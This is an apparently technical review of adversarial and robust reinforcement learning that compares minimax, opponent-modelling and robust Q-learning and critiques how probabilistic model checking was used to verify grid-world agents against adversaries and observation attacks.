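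Newer work drops the assumption that the two sides have exactly opposed aims. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns the transition probabilities of a two-player game from experience. With high probability, it either returns a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by more than a small amount ε, or correctly reports that the game has no exact equilibrium of the kind studied. However, the learner has to control both players while it explores, which is possible in a simulator but not with a real adversary, who may also refuse to play the equilibrium strategy.

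### Learning a model of the opponent

Minimax Q-learning gives up reward when the opponent is not the worst possible one. Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, instead have the agent forecast what its opponent will do. The agent again stores a value for each pair of actions, but it averages over the opponent's actions instead of assuming the worst:

Q(s, a, b) ← Q(s, a, b) + α (r + γ max over a′ of Σ p(b′ | s′) Q(s′, a′, b′) − Q(s, a, b))

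Here b is the opponent's action, the sum runs over its possible next actions b′, and p(b′ | s′) is the forecast probability of each. The simplest way to forecast is to count how often the opponent has chosen each action in the past.

In the corner game, suppose the opponent has gone right nine times out of ten. The agent then expects 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 80 = −82 from going right and 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−100) = 8 from going down. The agent therefore goes down and, if its forecast is correct, averages 36 points more than the minimax policy. But an opponent that notices this can switch to going down, and the agent then gets −100 each time until its forecast adjusts to the switch.

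A more careful agent can therefore model an opponent that predicts the agent's moves. Gallego and colleagues call an agent level-1 if it treats its opponent as following simple habits, and level-2 if it treats its opponent as level-1. A level-2 agent learns a second table of Q-values for the opponent and uses it to predict the opponent's next move.

They tested this on a game with two boxes, one worth 50 points and the other −50. The adversary estimates which box the agent prefers and puts the prize in the other one. In the fuller account in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019, since revised), an ordinary Q-learner averaged about −20 points. A level-1 agent that gave more weight to recent moves broke even. A level-2 agent earned about 40, even though it modelled the adversary as a different kind of learner.

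An agent that reasons at a higher level does not always do better. A level-3 agent beat a level-2 opponent but failed to exploit a level-1 opponent, because it expected more sophisticated play. Gallego and colleagues therefore let the agent keep several models of the opponent and rely increasingly on those that predict best.

The revised paper tests this in Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way and both do worst if neither does. The opponent was LOQA, a 2024 algorithm designed to influence what its opponent learns. Neither the level-2 agent nor LOQA gave way, so both got −4 each time. The agent with several models correctly predicted that LOQA would not give way, so it did so itself and got −2, the best reward available against such an opponent.

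As with ordinary Q-learning, the convergence proof does not cover an adversary that keeps learning. The method also assumes that the agent finds out its opponent's actions and rewards after each move. Gallego and colleagues argue that this is realistic in many security settings, where defenders use logs and investigations to find out what an attacker did.

### Robust Q-learning

Robust Q-learning guards against differences between the training and real transition probabilities, rather than against an explicit opponent. It assumes that the real probabilities lie within a specified uncertainty set. The tutorial *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines the goal as the highest possible worst-case return over this set.

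*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) introduced a simple version. It assumes that on each step, with probability R, something other than the training environment decides where the agent goes next. In the worst case, the agent lands in the lowest-valued state of all. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the update as

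Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ [(1 − R) V(s′) + R min V] − Q(s, a))

where V(s′) is the highest Q-value in the next state and min V is the lowest such value over all states. In an earlier example, a move cost one point and led to a state worth 40, so ordinary Q-learning calculated a value of 35. If R = 0.1 and a collision counts as a state worth −100, the bracket becomes 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × (−100) = 26, and the calculated value falls to 22.4.

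This version would be a weak defence on the grid because it ignores where the adversary is. The term R min V is the same for every action in every state, so it only adds a fixed penalty of 9 points per step. The factor 1 − R lowers the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81. The agent therefore gives less weight to future rewards, but it is no more careful near the adversary than far from it.

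Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use an uncertainty set in which, in the worst case, a share σ of the probability moves from the best outcomes to the worst state. The agent can learn this worst case from ordinary experience, without a model of the environment. It estimates which next states make up the best σ share and, when it reaches one, updates its Q-table as if it had landed in the lowest-valued state.

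Their bound on the number of samples is no larger than a known bound for ordinary Q-learning. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, its main term is ten times smaller. This shows that robustness need not require much more data, but it does not prove that robust learning is faster, because both are upper bounds. The training policy must still visit every combination of state and action, including the dangerous ones. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends robust learning to tasks where the long-run average reward matters.

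*Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows the tradeoff on a robot that collects cans. When the battery was low, the robust agent waited, while the ordinary Q-learner kept searching. The ordinary agent earned more when conditions were close to those in training. As conditions moved further from training, its reward fell quickly, and the robust agent earned more.

### Choosing between them

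The corner game shows how much the assumptions about the opponent matter. Minimax Q-learning guarantees −28. An agent with a correct forecast gets 8 if the opponent goes right nine times out of ten. A robust agent that allows for any move by the opponent values both of its own moves at −100, because it calculates the worst case for each action separately. This is equivalent to assuming that the opponent sees the agent's move before replying, in which case choosing at random doesn't help.

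| Method | What it assumes about the adversary | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best rule | It stays in its cell while the agent moves | Nothing beyond the next step | The agent almost never reached the goal |
| Minimax Q-learning | Its aims are opposed to the agent's, and the agent can observe its actions | The highest worst-case reward, after convergence | Less reward against weak opponents, and a linear program to solve at each step |
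| Opponent modelling | It behaves as forecast | The highest expected reward, if the forecast is right and the adversary's policy is fixed | Heavy losses if the forecast is wrong |
| Robust Q-learning | It can change outcomes only within a specified set | The highest worst-case reward within that set | Less reward when conditions match training |

None of these methods alone guarantees a limit on the probability of a collision. Minimax Q-learning best suits an agent whose opponent wants it to fail, because it is the only one of these methods that favors unpredictable behavior.

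Nouwou Mindom and colleagues did not try minimax Q-learning, and their training runs would probably have been too short for it. On their grid, a minimax table needs 1,296 × 16 = 20,736 entries, and 2,000 episodes of at most 100 steps provide at most 200,000 updates. The table for Littman's soccer game has about 19,000 entries, and a million steps were not enough to train it.

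## What did model checking show about the defended agents?

Nouwou Mindom and colleagues used the model checker PRISM to analyse four agents that had trained against the learning adversary and could see their neighbouring cells. One had no defence, two used reward shaping (one with the distance potential, the other with the no-collision potential), and one used modified Q-learning. The agent with the distance potential did best. But the analysis provides very little evidence about safety, because neither the model nor the properties include collisions.

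### The chain and the three properties

After 2,000 episodes of training, the researchers built a Markov chain of each agent's behaviour over the next 100 episodes. Its states are the 36 cells of the grid, numbered from 0 (the start) to 35 (the goal). The transition probabilities come from the Q-function, which determines the agent's moves. The paper gives no formula for turning Q-values into probabilities and does not explain how the 100 episodes were used. Presumably the agent kept playing and the chain contains the moves it made.

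PRISM then checked three properties:

- The agent reaches the goal again and again with probability 1: P≥1 (G F goal)
- How likely is the agent to reach the goal within 100 steps? P=? (F≤100 goal)
- How likely is it to reach the goal at some time? P=? (F goal)

G means "always", so G F goal requires that at every point of the run, a visit to the goal is still to come. According to the PRISM manual page *The P operator*, such a formula means that something happens infinitely often. It goes beyond PCTL, but PRISM can check it.

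| Agent | Goal again and again with probability 1 | Goal within 100 steps | Goal at some time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | False | 0 | 0 |
| Distance potential | True | 0.1 | 1 |
| No-collision potential | False | 0 | 0 |
| Modified Q-learning | False | 0 | 0 |

The first column gives no information beyond what is in the last. An episode ends at the goal, so the modeller must decide what the chain does next. Volk and colleagues add a loop to the final state of every finished game, so the run stays there forever. Another option is to send the agent back to the start. Under either choice, the agent visits the goal infinitely often with probability 1 exactly when it reaches the goal at least once with probability 1.

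### What the bounds mean

The agent's probability of success is 0.1 within 100 steps and 1 with no step limit, so 0.1 is a lower bound only on its success in a longer game. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues describe 0.1 as a minimum probability and present the two results as lower and upper bounds on the agent's safety. The results are not a worst and a best case over different adversaries, because a Markov chain leaves no choices open.

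The upper bound of 1 is also uninformative, since no probability can exceed 1. It applies to a game without a time limit, whereas the real one stops after 100 steps. If the agent's chance of reaching the goal were the same on every step, a 10% chance within 100 steps would mean it needs about 950 steps on average, compared with ten for the shortest route.

Only the 100-step probability matches the rules of the game. It should equal the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal.

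### A chain without collisions

None of the three properties searches for collision-free paths, although the paper says the verification will. The chain could not support such a search anyway, because each of its 36 states represents only the agent's cell. It has no collision state and does not record where the adversary is.

The probability of 1 for reaching the goal with no step limit confirms that the chain did not record collisions. The agent with the distance potential still had a 5% collision rate at the end of training, and a collision ends the episode. If the chain had recorded collisions, the agent's probability of reaching the goal could have been at most about 0.95.

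A small example shows how collisions can disappear from such a chain. Suppose an adversary blocks a doorway on every second step. A careful agent waits if the doorway is blocked and goes through on the next step. A reckless agent walks in without looking and collides with the adversary half the time.

A chain that records only moves from one cell to another omits these collisions. An episode that ends in the doorway has no next move, so every recorded move out of the doorway comes from an episode in which the agent survived. The reckless agent therefore gets a probability of 1 of reaching the goal, and it even looks better than the careful agent because it never waits. A chain calculated directly from the Q-values has the same flaw, since Q-values determine only which moves the agent chooses.

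The chain also misrepresents the careful agent. This agent finds the doorway blocked on half of its visits, so one in three of its recorded steps in front of the doorway is a wait. The chain therefore gives it a 1/9 probability of waiting at least twice in a row, which it never does. This happens because the agent's next move depends on the adversary's position, which the state leaves out. The chain instead averages over everything the adversary did, so at best it describes the agent against that one adversary.

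Chains built from recorded runs can include failures. Dong, Zhao and Huang, in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, assessed a wheeled robot that had learned to drive around obstacles. Their chain has five states, from negligible risk to a crash, based on the distance to the nearest obstacle. They combined it with a second chain that records whether the mission is still in progress, and defined safety as the probability of finishing the mission without a crash.

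Dong and colleagues also checked how many runs they needed and found that the results were stable from about 300, three times the number of episodes used to estimate each chain in the grid study. Their chain is still an estimate, and it too leaves out relevant information, such as whether an obstacle is moving towards or away from the robot.

### Comparing the chain with the training rewards

The chain disagrees with the earlier estimate that the agent with the distance potential reached the goal in about 64% of episodes. That estimate comes from its average reward of 22.6 points per episode. With 91 points for the shortest route and about −100 for a timeout or a collision, the share p of successful episodes satisfies

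91p − 100(1 − p) = 22.6

which gives p = 0.64, compared with 0.1 from the chain.

This estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Longer routes earn less than 91 points and late collisions lose more than 100, so either would mean the agent needed more successes to reach the same total. The estimate covers all of training, whereas the chain describes the episodes that followed. But the average reward at the end of training was 29.0, which gives a success rate of 68%, so the agent had not become worse.

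A more important assumption is that the totals exclude the shaping rewards. If they include them, with γ = 0.9 and the negative distance as the potential, the agent could wait in the starting corner without lowering its total, because the shaping reward would cancel the point lost on each step. A success rate of about 20% could then explain the total, but that rate is still twice the chain's figure.

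The next table applies the same estimate to all four agents. The collision figures again come from the adversary's total reward.

| Agent | Goal within 100 steps, according to the chain | Success rate estimated from rewards | Episodes ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | Near 0% | 38% |
| Distance potential | 10% | 64% | 5% |
| No-collision potential | 0% | 19% | 32% |
| Modified Q-learning | 0% | Near 0% | 0.07% |

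The chain is consistent with the rewards for the two agents that almost never reached the goal, but not for the two with reward shaping. For the no-collision potential, the probability of reaching the goal is 0 even with no step limit, which means that the chain contains no path to the goal. Yet an agent that succeeds in 19% of episodes has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing 100 episodes in a row.

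The 10% for the distance potential would be poor even for an agent that had learned nothing. On a grid with no adversary, an agent that picks each of the four moves with equal probability reaches the opposite corner within 100 steps 41% of the time. It needs 170 steps on average, assuming it stays in place when it walks into a wall.

### Possible causes of the gap

One possible cause is the conversion of Q-values into move probabilities. An agent that always took the highest-valued move for its cell would either reach the goal within 35 steps or repeat a cell and loop forever, so the two probabilities would both be 0 or both be 1. The chain for the distance potential gives 0.1 and 1, so it must contain some random moves. These values would fit an agent that goes back and forth between a few cells and escapes only through a rare random move.

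The real agent might not get stuck this way. It has one table of Q-values for when it can see the adversary and another for when it cannot. A chain that uses only one table, or mixes the two, could contain loops that do not occur in the game.

Differences between training runs are another possible explanation. The rewards are averages over 50 runs, but the paper does not state which runs the chains come from. An average success rate of 19% could come from ten runs in which the agent nearly always succeeds and forty in which it never does. A chain built from one of those forty would correctly give 0 but would not describe the defence as a whole.

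The agent may also have kept learning or exploring during the 100 episodes, which would mean its transition probabilities were still changing. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues published their code, so other researchers could look for the cause there.

A routine comparison between the chain and new episodes would have exposed the problem. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents a method for fitting Markov chains to recorded runs of agents based on large language models, with separate final states for success and failure. It fits each chain to half of the runs and compares the chain's predictions with the other half. In seven simulated test cases, the predicted and observed probabilities of success by a given step differed by at most 0.053. For the distance potential on the grid, the difference is about 0.54.

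The method also tests whether earlier states help predict the next one when the current state is known. If they do, the states leave out relevant information, as in the doorway example. Comparing success times alone can miss this. It detected no problem in any of 15 sets of artificial runs whose next step depended on the previous two states, whereas the memory test rejected the chain in all 15.

Results of exactly 0 also need caution, because an agent that does not reach the goal in 100 recorded episodes could still have a success rate of up to 3%, at the 95% confidence level. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* adds one to every count so that an event missing from the records does not get a probability of zero. On the grid, it would make sense to do this only for moves between neighbouring cells, since the agent cannot jump.

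### The study's own conclusion

Nouwou Mindom and colleagues conclude that none of the four scenarios is safe for the agent. This may well be true, but it does not follow from their three properties. The agent with modified Q-learning hardly ever collided and the undefended agent often did, but the model checker gives both identical results because neither reaches the goal. The only agent to pass had about 70 times as many collisions as the one with modified Q-learning.

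The evidence that the defences reduce collisions comes from the training runs. The formal part of the study shows that researchers can extract a Markov chain from a Q-learner and check it with PRISM, but it does not bound the probability of a collision.

### A model that includes the adversary

Calculating that probability requires each state to contain both positions, which raises the number of states from 36 to 1,296. The patrols need fewer states because the model only has to record their progress along their route.

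| What the state records | Number of states |
|---|---|
| The agent's cell | 36 |
| The agent's cell and the stage of the three-cell patrol | 36 × 4 = 144 |
| The agent's cell and the stage of the five-cell patrol | 36 × 8 = 288 |
| The agent's cell and the learning adversary's cell | 36 × 36 = 1,296 |
| The agent's cell and the cells of two learning adversaries | 36 × 36 × 36 = 46,656 |

With one learning adversary, the modeller can merge the 36 combinations of positions in which the agent and the adversary share a cell into one collision state, and the 35 in which the agent alone is at the goal into one goal state. This leaves 1,225 ordinary states. The model also needs a separate initial state, because the agent and the adversary start in the same cell without colliding. The total of 1,228 states is small for a model checker, since the full version of Volk and colleagues' board game has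 about 22,500.

Models of this kind already existed in 2021. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) used a five-by-five grid on which an agent has to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. The state contains both positions and the number of collisions so far. The agent has to stay within a set number of collisions with a probability of at least 0.9.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* includes a similar grid with two moving obstacles and 15,625 states. The trained agent's probability of a collision within 100 steps was 0.84. The highest probability over all policies was 1, so a calculation that ignored the trained policy would have given no useful upper bound on the agent's risk.

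In this case, the chain roughly agrees with the training record. The agent earned 100 points for each step without a collision and averaged 6,194 points per episode, or about 62 safe steps. If the risk were the same on every step, a collision probability of 0.84 within 100 steps would mean an average of about 54 safe steps.

### Properties that separate safety from success

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives two requirements for a robot that would also suit the grid agent. The probability of ever colliding must be at most 0.01, and the probability of reaching the goal without first colliding must be at least 0.99. In the grid game, both requirements would need a limit of 100 steps, and a run with neither a collision nor success would be a timeout. If the model matched the training record, the distance potential would give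 a collision probability of about 0.05 and a success probability of about 0.64. Modified Q-learning would give a collision probability of about 0.0007 and a success probability of nearly 0.

An experiment by Gross shows why the safety requirement is worth checking directly. A large language model wrote the weights of a small neural network that had to satisfy a requirement about fuel reserves. In one run, a round of corrections raised the network's agreement with a set of optimal actions to 98.4% but left it violating the requirement. Storm detected the violation, and after one more round of corrections the network satisfied the requirement again.

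A model checker can also start the calculation from any state, which helps to identify dangerous states. *COOL-MC* (2022) describes an agent that crosses a slippery frozen lake to fetch a Frisbee. The agent is certain to reach a particular cell, but if it then slips into a neighbouring one, its probability of reaching the Frisbee falls to 0.76. On the six-by-six grid, the same calculation would show which combinations of positions are most dangerous for each agent.

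### Fixing the adversary's moves or leaving them open

The transition probabilities now depend on two policies. Let x and y be the positions of the agent and the adversary, π the agent's policy and σ the adversary's. If both move at once, the probability of going from (x, y) to (x′, y′) is

P((x, y), (x′, y′)) = Σ π(a | x, y) · σ(b | x, y)

where the sum runs over all pairs of moves a and b that take the agent from x to x′ and the adversary from y to y′. Because the state contains both positions, the model can use the correct table of Q-values for each situation. Both sides have to stop learning first, or the probabilities would keep changing.

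If σ is the trained adversary's policy, the collision probability holds only for that adversary. The modeller can instead leave the adversary's choice of moves open, and Pmax then covers every adversary that can make those moves.

Researchers no longer have to write such models by hand. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a collection of grid worlds with additional agents, which may move at random or act as adversaries. Their software translates each world into an MDP or a stochastic game in PRISM's language.

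The modeller still has to get the rules right, including the order of moves. Suppose the agent with modified Q-learning prefers to go right from the starting corner, and the adversary can make any legal move. If both move at once, the adversary can also go right, so the highest probability of a collision on the first move is 1. If the adversary moves first and the agent can see where it went, the agent goes down instead, so the probability is 0.

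## Can a guarantee cover every adversary, including ones never met in training?

A guarantee can cover adversaries that nobody has trained or tested against, provided the model includes the moves they can make. For an agent with a fixed policy, the guarantee is Pmax, the worst-case collision probability. The guarantee doesn't cover an adversary that can do something the model leaves out, such as moving two cells at once or tampering with the agent's sensors.

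### Attacks on what the agent sees

A modeller can also include tampering by treating it as another set of choices. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) does this for agents whose state is a list of whole numbers, called features, such as the coordinates of the agent and two obstacles. The attacker can change one chosen feature by at most ε before the agent sees it. The agent then acts on the false state, but the attack does not change the real state.

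For each real state s, the program goes through every false state s′ that the attacker could show the agent, looks up the policy's action there, and collects the results:

Ω(s) = { π(s′) : s′ differs from s by at most ε in the chosen feature }

If the set contains one action, the attacker has no influence in that state. If it contains several, the attacker can pick any of them. Keeping only these actions in the original MDP gives a new MDP in which every choice belongs to the attacker, so Pmax and Pmin cover every attack of this kind. Gross and colleagues call a policy (ε, α)-robust for a property if no such attack changes the property's probability by more than α:

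|P* − P| ≤ α

Here P is the probability without an attack, and P* is Pmax if the attacker wants to raise that probability or Pmin if the attacker wants to lower it.

Their example has five states, numbered 0 to 4. The property is reaching state 2, which never happens under the ordinary policy, so P = 0. With ε = 1, the attacker can show the agent state 0, 1 or 2 when it is in state 1. If the attacker shows state 2, the agent takes the action meant for state 2, which leads from state 1 to state 2. Changing what the agent sees in that one state is therefore enough to make Pmax = 1, so the policy is not robust for any α below 1.

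The definition limits only the change in a probability, so a policy that collides half the time whatever the attacker does is robust with α = 0. A safety requirement should therefore limit Pmax.

Gross and colleagues compared this worst case with two actual attacks on agents trained by deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every feature by ε in the direction that most increases the network's error. Their property impact attack applies the same shift to a single feature. They use model checking to find the feature whose shift changes the property's probability most. The table gives the results as printed, with ε = 2 for the fuel level and ε = 1 otherwise.

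| Event | Feature changed | Probability without attack | Pmax through that feature | Change from one-feature attack | Change from FGSM on all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives its passenger around forever | "Done" flag | 0 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | Fuel level | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Collision with a moving obstacle | Obstacle's position | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
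| Blackout in a power grid | Non-renewable output | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Bankruptcy of a stock trader | Selling price | 0 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0 |

An attacker who picks the best false price in every state bankrupts the stock trader with probability 0.81. The trader looked almost safe under the other two attacks, because FGSM never bankrupted it and the one-feature attack did so with probability 0.08.

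Two of the starting probabilities are probably misprints. FGSM cannot have raised the probability of a blackout by 0.98 if it started at 0.2. Gross and colleagues also give the largest possible changes as 0.86 for the collision and 0.95 for the blackout, which would fit starting values of 0.01 and 0.02.

For these two events, FGSM did slightly more damage than the supposed worst case. It can do so because it changes all the features at once, while the worst case covers only changes to one. The guarantee therefore does not cover every observation attack of size ε. Covering them all would take many more queries to the network. The collision task has seven features, so with ε = 1 the program would have to query up to 3⁷ = 2,187 false states for each real one, instead of three.

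The checks took between 2 and 65 seconds. They need more memory than a test of one attack, because an MDP with open choices usually has more reachable states than a Markov chain.

Gross and colleagues also retrained the taxi agent for 5,000 episodes against the attack on its "done" flag. That attack's effect on the probability fell from 0.19 to 0, but an attack on any other feature now changed the probability by 1, the largest change possible.

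### Checking several trained agents at once

*Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) extended COOL-MC to teams that share a reward. In every state, the program gives each agent its own view, combines their actions into a joint action, and adds only the states that this action can lead to.

The Markov chain induced by a trained team can be far smaller than the full MDP. In one task, four machines must finish two jobs on time and within budget. The full MDP has about 10 million states and 2 billion transitions, and Storm ran out of memory after 22 minutes. The trained team's induced chain has about 11,600 states and 27,000 transitions. Checking it took 2 hours and 20 minutes, and the team's probability of finishing both jobs was 0.58.

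The chain can also include an attack and a defence. Gross and colleagues attacked every agent with FGSM and defended some teams with denoisers, which are neural networks trained to restore the original observation. The attack raised the machines' probability of running out of money from 0.004 to 0.1 and the probability that three trains fail to reach their stations from 0.01 to 0.1. With denoisers, both probabilities returned to their original values.

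In a third task, agents around a table share forks with their neighbours, and the run ends if one starves or two reach for the same fork. The probability of such a failure was 0 without an attack and 1 under attack. With the denoiser, it was 1 even without an attack, so the defence itself caused the failure. A model of the agents alone would not have shown this.

The number of agents still limits the method. The program must handle every combination of actions, and with two actions per agent, that number doubles with each new agent. The method worked with 18 agents at the table, but at 19 the model became too large to read in.

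*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) applies the same idea to games in which players take turns. The state records whose turn it is, and the program queries only that player's network. In a gambling game, Storm could handle the full model for at most 23 players, at which size the model had about 100 million states. The chain for 100 trained players had 100 states and took about five minutes to check.

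A simplified Pokémon battle was harder. The calculation for a whole battle did not finish within 24 hours, but Gross could analyse the endgame. With five hit points each and no healing items left, the first player wins with probability 0.34 and the second with 0.66.

The first player's 0.34 applies only against the opponent it faced, and the results for teams apply only to FGSM attacks. To cover every opponent, the modeller has to leave the second player's moves unspecified, which brings back many of the states that the method avoids. With 20 hit points and one healing item, the chain for the two trained players has 6,720 states, while the full model has 31.5 million.

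### When both sides choose

With the agent's policy fixed, Pmax measures how safe that agent is. It does not reveal whether another policy would do better. For this, both sides' choices have to stay open, which makes the model a stochastic game. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the value is the highest probability of success that the agent can guarantee:

V = max over π of min over σ of P(success under π and σ)

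Here π is the agent's policy and σ is the adversary's. If V is 0.8, training cannot produce an agent that succeeds 90% of the time against every adversary in the model.

PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, can compute such values. A question about the grid would look like this:

⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ Pmax=? (¬collision U≤100 goal)

The name in double brackets is the player trying to maximise the probability, while the others try to minimise it.

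In a turn-based game, each player sees the other's last move before choosing, so one fixed action per state is enough for an optimal strategy when there is no deadline. In a concurrent game, both choose at the same time, so the agent may have to choose at random, as in the corner game. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) relies on the minimax theorem, a classical result that every finite one-round game of this kind has a value. This value is both the most one player can guarantee by choosing at random and the least to which the other can limit that player.

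A small pursuit game shows how this works over several rounds. The agent is in a room with two doors, one solid and one made of glass. In each round, the agent tries one door and the adversary guards one. If they choose different doors, the agent escapes. If both choose the solid door, the adversary catches the agent. If both choose the glass door, the agent sees the adversary in time and turns back, and they play another round.

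| Agent's probability of escaping | Adversary guards solid door | Adversary guards glass door |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tries solid door | 0 | 1 |
| Agent tries glass door | 1 | Value with one round fewer |

With one round left, turning back is worth nothing, so the best the agent can do is toss a coin and escape with probability 1/2. With two rounds left, turning back is worth 1/2. If the agent tries the solid door with probability p, it escapes with probability 1 − p when the adversary guards that door, and p + (1 − p)/2 when the adversary guards the glass one. The lower of the two is highest at p = 1/3, where both equal 2/3. In general, with n rounds left,

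V(n) = 1 / (2 − V(n − 1)) = n / (n + 1)

and the agent should try the solid door with probability 1/(n + 1). With 100 rounds, it can guarantee an escape probability of 0.990.

This result depends on the order of moves. The agent never escapes if the adversary sees its choice before moving, because the adversary always blocks the door the agent chose, but it always escapes if it sees the adversary's choice first. A modeller who models a simultaneous contest as a turn-based game can therefore get an escape probability of 0 or 1 when the correct value is 0.990.

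Without a deadline, the value is 1, but no policy reaches it. If the agent never tries the solid door, an adversary that always guards the glass door will keep it inside forever. If the agent tries the solid door with probability 0.001 in each round, it can still get caught with probability 0.001. Always trying the glass door guarantees that the agent is never caught, so that policy is enough if avoiding capture is the only requirement.

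The calculation used value iteration, which *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015) describes as the conceptually simplest algorithm for these games. In each round, the program builds a table like the one above for every state and solves it by linear programming.

Without a deadline, the program needs a rule for when to stop, and small changes between rounds are again an unreliable sign that the result is accurate. In the door game, successive values differ by less than a millionth after 1,000 rounds, but the result is still about 0.001 too low. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) is about this problem.

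### When the probabilities are uncertain too

An ordinary stochastic game leaves the players' choices open but gives every transition probability an exact value. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) instead lets each probability lie anywhere within an interval. It adds an imaginary player called nature, which picks the probabilities worst for the agent.

In the four-state example, an agent close to a patrolling opponent reached the goal with probability 0.7, collided with probability 0.1 and returned to the previous state with probability 0.2. If each figure could be wrong by 0.05 in either direction, the worst-case calculation starts from the lower limits of 0.65, 0.05 and 0.15, which add up to 0.85. It then assigns the remaining 0.15, starting with the worst outcome. The collision gets 0.10, raising it to its upper limit of 0.15, and the return gets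 the last 0.05. The probability of ever colliding becomes 0.15 / 0.8 = 0.1875, up from 0.125.

He and Parker's algorithm repeats three steps for every state:

1. For each pair of moves by the agent and the adversary, find nature's worst probabilities in this way.
2. Use them to fill in a table with the agent's value for each pair of moves.
3. Solve the table by linear programming to get the state's new value and both players' best strategies.

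Since nature and the adversary both work against the agent, the algorithm can treat them as one player. He and Parker proved that the value is the same whether nature chooses before or after the agent and the adversary, so step 1 needs only one calculation for each pair of moves.

They also state that, when there is no deadline, both players always have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. The door game is a counterexample, because the agent can get as close to the optimum as it likes but never reach it. This does not change the value, but the strategy that comes with it may be only nearly optimal.

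He and Parker added the method to PRISM-games and tested it on existing benchmarks. In one, a robot has to cross an n-by-n grid within n steps without crashing into a second robot, which does its best to prevent this. The robust version allows an error of 0.01 in every probability other than 0 and 1.

| Grid | States | Guaranteed success, exact probabilities | Guaranteed success, uncertain probabilities | Time, exact | Time, uncertain |
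|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 226 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.05 s | 0.09 s |
| 8 × 8 | 3,970 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.59 s | 0.97 s |
| 12 × 12 | 20,450 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 3.90 s | 7.21 s |

The six-by-six grid of Nouwou Mindom and colleagues is between the first two rows in size, so this kind of calculation would probably take about a second.

He and Parker report that allowing for uncertainty never more than doubled the running time in zero-sum games, although the time for one small radio-jamming example did slightly more than double, from 1.39 to 2.94 seconds. Allowing for uncertainty sometimes saved time. For a network protocol model with 2.2 million states, the robust calculation took 71 minutes and the ordinary one took 78, because the values converged in fewer iterations.

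Games in which the players have different but not opposed aims are much harder. For these games, He and Parker look for pairs of strategies that neither player would want to change, whatever the environment's probabilities are. On the 12 × 12 grid, this raised the time from 9 seconds to 48 minutes, and in another robot example no such pair existed. Such a pair also gives a weaker guarantee, because it assumes that the other player follows its strategy.

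Intervals limit each probability separately and cannot express a relationship between them. Castro and D'Argenio (2025), in *Polytopal Stochastic Games*, allow any set of linear limits. In their example, two robots take turns on an uneven field. One tries to reach the far end and the other tries to catch it, and either may slide in a direction it did not choose. On flat ground, the probabilities of sliding left and right have to satisfy

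left ≥ (1 − q) · right and right ≥ (1 − q) · left

where q measures how uncertain the terrain is. With q = 0.2, each must be at least 80% as likely as the other.

Infinitely many sets of probabilities satisfy such limits. Together they form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Castro and D'Argenio proved that the players can do equally well by considering only the corners, which turns the problem into an ordinary turn-based game. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of possible next states, but Castro and D'Argenio expect it to stay small in practice. Deciding whether the agent can guarantee a given probability is in NP ∩ coNP, so both a "yes" and a "no" have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. They left building a tool for later work.

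### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The main objection to worst-case values is that they can be correct without helping to choose an agent. For example, suppose the learning adversary in the 2021 grid may make any legal move, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. It can then walk straight to the goal and wait there, and no agent can get there first because both start in the same corner. Every agent's guaranteed probability of success is therefore 0, including the one with the distance potential, which reached the goal in an estimated 64% of training episodes.

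The robot benchmark raises a similar doubt. An error of 0.01 in each probability lowered the guarantee on the largest grid from 0.52 to 0.42, because the losses add up along the route. The lower figure assumes that the probabilities take their worst values in every state at once. A hostile opponent might well look for that combination, but there is no reason to expect measurement errors to produce it.

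But the modeller decides what the adversary can do. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that adversarial training usually looks for the worst case within an uncertainty set, and that the attacker may act on anything from the agent's observations to the transition probabilities. A smaller set gives a less pessimistic result. On the grid, the modeller could bar the adversary from the goal. An agent with unpredictable moves would then have some chance of getting past the adversary, and the modeller could use the calculation to tell good agents from bad ones.

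The choice of limit matters a lot. Suppose the agent in the four-state example must keep its collision probability below 0.2 against an opponent that may chase it.

| Limit on the opponent | Highest collision probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.375 |
| At most one chase per run | 0.325 |
| Chases with probability at most 0.2 at each encounter | 0.175 |
| Never chases | 0.125 |

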